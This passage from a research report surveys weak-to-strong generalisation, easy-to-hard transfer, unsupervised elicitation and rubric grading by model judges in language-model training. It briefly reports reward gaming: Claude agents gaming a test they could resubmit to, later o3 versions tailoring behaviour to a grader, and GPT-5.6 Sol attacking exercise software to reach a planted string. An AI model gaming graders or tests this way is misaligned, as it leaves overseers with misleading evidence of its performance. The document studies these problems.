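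Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 661.5% for a student that was only 1.72 points more accurate than its supervisor, because the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as science and ethics, and chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. Their third task was reward modelling, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT.

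| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What the best method added |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | For the widest gap in size, a rise from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Higher PGR, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10–20 points |

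A PGR of 10% means that most of the benefit of the larger model's size is lost. Suppose a small reward model predicts people's choices 60% of the time and a large one trained on those choices predicts them 70% of the time (invented figures). The large model would reach only 61% if it were trained on the small one's labels instead. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its plain form will probably work poorly for superhuman models. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of the researchers, called the result some evidence that RLHF won't scale, but said that this was reasoning by analogy and not proof.

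The labels treated as correct for reward modelling were human choices. Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low figure, because they shrink the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Systematic errors might, since a student that avoided a common human mistake would be marked wrong. Burns and colleagues didn't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions.

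A different method worked best for each task. For the language questions, it was a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. The modified target also includes the student's own prediction, rounded to 1, with weight α. At 0.75, the value of α for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student's prediction barely changes. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learns the task from the supervisor's labels. The formula preserves the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong.

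In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. This helped on chess because training directly on a weaker model's labels worked well there when the two models were close in size and badly when they were far apart. Bootstrapping helped little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

Reward modelling improved when the student was trained to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the answers people had ranked worst, before it saw any labels. This text contained no preferences, but training on it may have made the difference between good and bad answers easier to pick out. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the performance gap recovered (PGR) to 30–40%. But finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer who needed this method wouldn't have.

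Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward models and never trained a policy on them. Even a PGR of 40% therefore wouldn't show how well such a reward model works once a policy learns to exploit its errors.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A large model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the developer wants, rather than teach it what correct code is, and labels that are often wrong may be good enough for that.

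The supervisor's errors also have to be hard to learn, so that they cancel out as random errors do. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that small models' errors are hard to learn. Larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often, even though they were trained to match its labels and had more capacity to do so.

One objection is that the students' original training text probably contained similar questions and answers, so the labels may only have drawn out what the students had already learned from human writing. To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels and so had no earlier examples of the task. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap.

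### Why a student may copy its supervisor instead

Training rewards the student for matching the labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student given plain training would imitate the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it had started to learn the supervisor's errors.

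A student's rate of agreement with its supervisor can also show that it is copying the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student agrees with it on 70%, so a student that agrees more often must be repeating some mistakes. Students trained without the confidence loss often exceeded that rate. The confidence loss reduced this excess agreement, and in a few cases the student gave the correct answer more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

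Burns and colleagues then varied how easy the errors were to copy, using simple classifiers on science questions:

- When the supervisor used only a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce its judgements and gained almost nothing over it.
- When the labels had the same number of errors, but placed at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
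- When the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy, the student came close to that supervisor's original accuracy. It had got rid of the random errors and kept the others.

In an extreme version, every question included the supervisor's verdict, so the student could simply copy it. On the language tasks, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

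A chatbot learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what an annotator will say. It could then learn to repeat the annotator's mistakes, much as later versions of o3 adjusted their behaviour to what they predicted a grader would favour.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. Its bounds on the student's errors depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and they suggest that the student should not be trained for too long. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copies its supervisor perfectly is not guaranteed any improvement.

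### Later results on preference data

Le and colleagues studied reward models with newer open models, using supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. Each student was trained on weak labels for one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested on that dataset and on two others covering the same trait. With plain training, the student beat its supervisor on its own dataset in 9 of 12 cases and on the other datasets in 22 of 24. The average gains were only 1.2 points on its own dataset and 2.4 points on the others. They were also uneven, with one student trained on UltraFeedback gaining 5.8 points on one of the other datasets and 0.6 on the second.

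The paper warns that good results on the training dataset can hide poor results elsewhere. Plain students fell 1.0 point short of the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Only 1.15 of those 6.4 points came from the weak labels, and the rest remained when the student trained on correct labels. Most of the shortfall on the other datasets therefore came from differences between groups in what they considered a helpful answer, which better supervision on the original dataset wouldn't fix.

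Le and colleagues also tried penalising drift in the student's internal representations from their state before training. On other datasets, this cut the performance loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. That fits the idea that the large model already has a useful concept of a good answer, which training on weak labels can damage.

Weak labels can beat human ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled HH-RLHF for a student about ten times its size. The student scored 64.4 when trained on the human labels, 65.9 when trained on the small model's labels, and 67.7 when trained on only the most confident 30% of those labels. Both models are very small, and part of the gain from filtering may come from selecting clear-cut comparisons. The human labels in HH-RLHF are also probably noisy, which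 would make them easier to beat. Burns and colleagues had found that keeping only confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70–80%.

### Training on easy tasks and hoping for the best on hard ones

A developer could also avoid wrong labels by asking people to judge only what they can judge well. The model would train on school mathematics and short programs, and the developer would rely on it applying what it learned to research mathematics and large codebases. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Every developer who lets annotators skip difficult items already depends on it to some extent.

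An early study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), found that training on easy questions recovered 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard ones gave. Easy data could even be better when labels for hard questions were noisier or more expensive, which is the situation this approach is meant for. But the experiments could use only questions that people had labelled reliably, and the benefit seemed to shrink when the gap in difficulty was large.

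Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy chess puzzles also improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a difficulty rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, these models did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and the trained model could do worse on distant levels than before training. Some of this may be due to small training sets, since a tenth of the smallest benchmark is only about 76 questions.

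The training method seems to matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning was the only method that didn't carry over from easy planning problems to hard ones, and that reinforcement learning worked best. A 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which Kordi and colleagues discuss, found that reward models could transfer to harder problems even when models fine-tuned to solve easy ones might not, which would be good for RLHF.

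These studies also use different definitions of "hard." Kordi and colleagues found that the questions hard for people are often not the ones hard for models. An RLHF developer needs transfer from questions annotators can judge to questions they can't, some of which may be easy for the model. Their results therefore don't show directly how far human supervision would transfer. The chess ratings do measure difficulty for people, at least for solving a whole puzzle, and the transfer stopped in that case.

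### Using the model's own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the supervisor. Their method searches for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole. It starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises them to raise this score:

score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

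α here sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction might be a pair of different answers to one sum that both have the label "true". The method uses no correct labels, but people still write the question that the labels answer.

This study compared the method with training on real human labels. In one task, people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test questions and 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples they labelled for training. The model reached about 80% accuracy when trained on either its own labels or correct ones, but did much worse when trained on the human labels. The training set was tiny, so this doesn't show how well the model would do with more labels from the same people.

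The researchers also used the method to train a reward model, and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety, and worse at mathematics and code. Another reward model gave the scores, so the comparison would miss any errors that model can't detect.

The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A developer who wants the model to judge by an unusual criterion still has to specify it somehow.

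Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, show that the wrong concept may stand out more than the intended one. They asked models to classify political statements as true or false, and most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, mentioning that a character agreed with a wrong solution to a sum could mislead the methods. The methods also did badly when some questions had no factual answer and when nearly all the training examples were correct, as they might be if a developer were looking for rare sabotage. Training on easy tasks had the same weaknesses, and combining it with the model's own labels only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues think earlier results looked better than they should because the usual test datasets lack these problems.

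### AI agents look for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate this research by assigning nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise the PGR on a set of chat preferences. The supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

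A score of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it held up on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, twice the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The agents could submit answers to the original test as often as they liked and sometimes gamed it, so the results on these new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97.

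The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data and training systems. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes it as one of the best and lists its PGR as 0.78.

The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, then combines the label with the student's own estimate of which answer is better. Suppose answer A is better, but the supervisor labels B as better, and its labels are right 60% of the time on such pairs (these numbers are invented). If the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is 61%, which overrides the label. If the student gives A only 52%, the combined probability is 42%, and the wrong label stands. On the production data, the student's estimates were too close to 50% to correct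 many labels, which helps explain the failure.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited those judgments poorly, because they made the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They tried only one idea at this scale, so better results may still be possible. But a model may also have no clear judgment on production comparisons, in which case it could not correct its supervisor's labels.

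### How people's errors differ from a small model's

Burns and colleagues warned that a small model is an imperfect substitute for a human annotator. Large models train on text full of human mistakes, but not on the mistakes of small models. A large model may therefore imitate a human annotator more easily than it could imitate a small model, in which case the experiments would make weak supervision look better than it is.

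The small supervisors were also unusually helpful because they had trained on correct labels for the same kind of task and gave probabilities that usually matched how often they were right. A human annotator typically gives one choice, and when people do report their confidence, it can be misplaced, as it was for the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers. The small models also labelled fixed sets of examples rather than the outputs of a policy being trained to produce answers they would rate highly.

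People have some advantages over weaker models as supervisors. In the crowd studies described earlier, a model's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with another model's. If the same is true of a student and its human annotators, the student will more often be right where they are wrong. People also know what they want from a model, and the student can learn arbitrary preferences, such as a fondness for poems about the sun, only from them.

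Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having third graders supervise the strongest models, since adults could then check the results. If no one can judge the work, the performance gap recovered (PGR) can't be calculated, because both the ceiling and the test need correct labels. A developer would have to choose a method using tasks with known answers and trust it on the rest, which is another case of easy-to-hard generalisation.

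## Replacing the label with rubrics, model judges and automatic checks

Weak-to-strong training tries to get more out of flawed labels, but many developers now avoid asking for a label on each output. Instead, an expert lists in advance what a good answer contains, and a model checks every new answer against that list. OpenAI built HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical answers, this way.

### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

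HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, or about ten per conversation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. Then

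score = (total points of the criteria met) / (highest total possible)

Suppose someone with a cold has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a chatbot whether antibiotics would help and how to make up the missed dose. The chatbot replies, "Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes colds. Take a double dose of warfarin tonight and let your clinic know." The first two criteria in the table are from HealthBench, and the rest of the example is invented.

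| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose | −8 | Yes |
| Tells the user to contact the clinic | +5 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | +4 | No |

The answer earns 7 − 8 + 5, or 4 points out of 16, which is 25%. Without the double dose it would score 75%. Points for harmless additions can outweigh a dangerous mistake. If the answer kept the double dose and added the signs of bleeding, it would score 50%, more than the 44% for a short, safe answer that only explains about antibiotics.

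OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, which consist of 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 of the physicians. The usual measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases deserving the verdict it finds. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. Random guessing at the physicians' rate would give 0.5.

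GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, it scored 0.707, and physicians judged against one another scored 0.681. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, reports that model graders scored lower than physicians on 52 of the English conversations, at 0.667–0.674 compared with 0.728. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but all these scores are less than halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

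OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on it, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, and that answers written by physicians scored 43.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional and 58.3 on the original HealthBench.

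Listing what an answer should cover is probably easier than covering all of it, which may explain why physicians scored so low on criteria physicians wrote. This is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to supervise models that outperform them. The rubric may also reward thoroughness that patients don't need, but thoroughness isn't the models' only advantage. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed answers directly and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those from physicians who had unlimited time and internet access.

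### From a score to a reward

HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of score can train a policy. The policy writes several answers to one question and the model judge scores each, so nobody has to compare them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The two warfarin answers scored 25% and 75%, which average 50%, so training would make the first less likely and the second more likely.

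In Ye and Benton's experiments, described earlier, training on rubric rewards produced up to about 35% of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own scores. However, the rubric helped only the weaker of the two judges.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a model judge's verdicts as the reward on a much larger scale. They trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open NVIDIA model, to write proofs for olympiad problems. They chose 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, because a problem provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 proofs each. At ten minutes per proof, a person would need about 341 hours to grade the 2,048 proofs in a single step.

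The reward and the scores on separate test problems both rose quickly. But GPT-5.5 graded the test answers, so a mistake that both it and the training judge missed would have looked like progress on both measures.

### Written principles and automatic checks

HealthBench's criteria are mostly specific to particular conversations, but a developer can also write principles that apply to every request. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and a principle, such as preferring the less harmful answer, and picks one. The developer trains a reward model on its choices, as ordinary RLHF does with human comparisons. The model also criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and is trained on the rewritten answers. In the original experiment, the AI comparisons covered only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

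For some tasks, a program can compute the reward. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of three numbers. One test checks that the function returns 2 for the inputs 1, 2, 3, and another checks that it returns 6 for 4, 6, 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both tests and gets the full reward. It would fail a test with 3, 1, 2, where the second number is 1 but the median is 2.

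The program that runs these tests makes no mistakes and always gives the same verdict. The flaw is in the choice of tests, as it was when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest ones. A proof checker such as Lean leaves less room for this kind of error, though the formal statement it checks can still differ from the intended claim.

### How far experts' time stretches

Rubrics help most with the first bottleneck, the number of judgements. Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The grading took 41,180 decisions about individual criteria. None of the team's human coders had clinical expertise, so GPT-4.1 made all the decisions. At one minute each, they would have taken a physician 686 hours. Physicians had written the criteria over a year earlier,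 for a test of chatbots. Comparisons go out of date faster because each new policy needs new ones.

However, criteria become less useful as models improve. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, which would mean that better answers no longer reliably get higher scores. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by only 1.8 points on HealthBench but by 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional, for which physicians had to write new rubrics.

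By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics. That is more than twice as many as InstructGPT's contractors could have ranked, even with nine outputs in every ranking. Rubrics still depend on people reading responses, but they make it possible to reuse what those people learned.

Written principles save even more expert time, since a few pages can cover every request. But the model judge must then supply all the specialist knowledge. For example, a principle in favour of safe medical advice doesn't include the fact that a double dose of warfarin is dangerous.

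Automatic checks cost almost nothing per output. Most of the expense is in building them, because someone must write the tests and, for tasks that involve using software, create a simulated workplace to run them in.

### What the author and the judge overlook

Breaking a judgement into small questions should make it more accurate, because it is easier to decide whether an answer recommends a double dose than whether it is good overall. But the rubric's author has to think of each question first. The warfarin rubric has no criterion about painkillers, so an answer that recommends ibuprofen for the cold loses no points, even though ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin. Agnoli and colleagues found that when a rubric anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of Google's summaries contained it. That figure excludes harmful claims that no physician anticipated.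 A rubric also gives no credit to an answer that recommends a better treatment than its author knew of.

Even a complete rubric helps only if the judge applies it correctly. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with 48 experts at grading mathematical proofs. Five models wrote the proofs, for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Seven model judges graded the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more was a pass.

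The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. In combinatorics, its scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. But in complex analysis, two judges scored 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts, probably because they penalized proofs for omitting steps that specialists consider routine.

A judge's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even when it misgrades many individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors partly cancelled in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed. From its overall pass rate of 74.1%, we can calculate that about 83% of the proofs it accepted were good. If it made errors at the same rates on harder problems,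 where only 10% of the proofs were good, that share would fall to about 21%.

Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers concluded that more detailed instructions bring little benefit. The test doesn't quite support that, because the experts had graded by the original rubric. If the model had followed the stricter one closely, its scores should have moved further from the experts'. The small change suggests that the new instructions barely affected its grading, which is also a problem for anyone relying on rubrics.

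A model that can solve hard problems may still be bad at grading solutions to them. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Moshkov and colleagues entered the 2026 olympiad with a system that wrote, judged and revised its own proofs. Three versions of Nemotron wrote the proofs, and two of them each judged every proof eight times. The system counted a problem as solved only if all 16 judgements gave its proof full marks. At the end of the contest, the judges' scores implied about 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave 30, one point above the threshold for gold.

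A separate jury of models graded the proofs afterwards and also arrived at about 32. The whole difference from the official score came from problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and the models gave roughly four in total. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The error was only two points out of 42, but it fell on the problems the system had failed to solve, where a developer most needs an accurate grade.

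The judges were better at ranking solutions than at scoring them. The team let the search continue after the contest, and it produced a new solution to problem 6 that the internal judges scored higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, then gave the new solution 4 points out of 7. If that grade is right, the judges had overrated the submitted solution but correctly ranked the new one above it. Training depends mainly on such rankings, so a judge that scores somewhat too high can still be useful.

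*QEDBench* has a more striking example, an algebra proof that assumed the fact it was meant to establish. A human expert noticed and gave it 0.5, but all seven model judges missed the circular reasoning. This case alone doesn't prove that the judges' errors are linked. The experts gave failing grades to about 440 proofs, and if each judge independently missed the errors in half of them, all seven would miss about three of the same proofs. Shi and colleagues' crowd study is better evidence because it measured the overlap directly and found that two models' errors were more strongly correlated than a model's and a person's.

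A panel of 16 model judges helps less than it appears to if the judges share blind spots, as with human annotators who all miss the same error. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had a related weakness. It agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

Running the code that comes with a proof can add evidence from outside the models. The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of research problems in number theory, drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had three small models grade solutions as correct, partial or seriously flawed. On code, the models agreed with human reviewers 54.2% of the time, the same rate as always giving the most common verdict. Most of their false positives were programs that verified only part of a proof.

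A pipeline that ran the code and compared it with the written argument raised agreement with the reviewers on code to 63.3%. On written proofs, false positives fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but verdicts stricter than the reviewers' rose from 13.9% to 18.0%, and overall agreement fell slightly. The reviewers also used AI summaries, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of the pipeline.

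### Where the disagreement goes

Physicians grading against yes-or-no criteria still split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, most of which had two graders. Two graders answering at random, with the same overall share of "met" verdicts, would split on about 35%. Unlike the three psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases.

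Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or missing information, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. More complete cases could therefore help a little, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A model judge hides the disagreement by giving a single verdict, and the result depends on which model the developer picks as the judge. OpenAI had reported a HealthBench score of 53.0 for its open model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build open medical models, reran the model at the same reasoning effort and got 59.9 with Gemma-4-31B as the grader and 69.3 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OpenAI's own tests, raising the reasoning effort to the maximum had increased the score only to 57.6.

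Gemma passed the usual test of a grader. Its agreement with physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. But that test covers only the 34 shared criteria, on which Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, which make up nearly all of the rubric. A uniform shift in scores would do no harm in training, but a judge that is lenient on some criteria and strict on others can change which answer scores higher.

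Whoever writes the rubric settles disagreements over what it should ask for, such as the psychiatrists' dispute about reminding users that they are talking to an AI. Whoever writes a set of principles settles such disagreements for every topic at once, so the choice of author matters even more. Automatic checks always give consistent results, but people can still dispute what they measure, as mathematicians did over the formal statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

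### Training towards the list

A policy trained on rubric scores learns whatever earns points. In the warfarin example, it could double its score by adding the signs of bleeding, without correcting the dose. It would also easily learn to add standard warnings that fit many rubrics. This is the same over-optimisation as before, with a checklist in place of a learned reward model.

Sensitivity to answer length is the best-documented weakness. OpenAI warns that long answers can score artificially high because they have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, it now subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 2.99 on HealthBench. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

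In *MeditronFO*, further training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points but also lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters. Adjusting for length at 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced the gain to 4.6. At OpenAI's HealthBench rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the gain would have disappeared. Some of the extra text may have been useful to patients, and neither adjustment distinguishes useful text from padding. Because the model was trained to imitate example answers and not on rubric rewards, the result shows that the points were easy to gain, but not that reinforcement learning had optimized for them.

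Direct evidence of a policy seeking out such weaknesses comes from other kinds of grader. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 increasingly did what they believed an automated code grader rewarded. OpenAI now tracks how often its models reason about how they will be graded.

Exact checks also need protection from tampering. OpenAI's system card describes hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden string. In some of the hardest ones, OpenAI planted a second string in the software that ran the exercise, which the model was not allowed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that software 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the actual problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI chose extreme cases and switched off its usual safeguards, so these rates don't describe normal use. OpenAI also says that its training penalises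 cheating, which requires detecting it.

### What the laboratories disclose

The Nemotron team published its data, code and trained models, so anyone can see that model judges supplied the reward for its proofs. The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes reinforcement learning and many worked examples of how to apply the Model Spec, the company's written principles. It mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" without explaining who or what does the grading. Its account of training doesn't mention human comparisons, though OpenAI may still use them.

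Anthropic also relies on written principles, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses how far the model endorses its "constitution". That card and the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 both have sections on crowd workers, so people evidently still do some of the work, even at the company that pioneered AI feedback.

OpenAI says that physicians' feedback becomes rubrics that help researchers measure its models' answers to health questions. It doesn't say whether rubric scores also serve as rewards, or how many of the 700,000 reviews, if any, became training labels.
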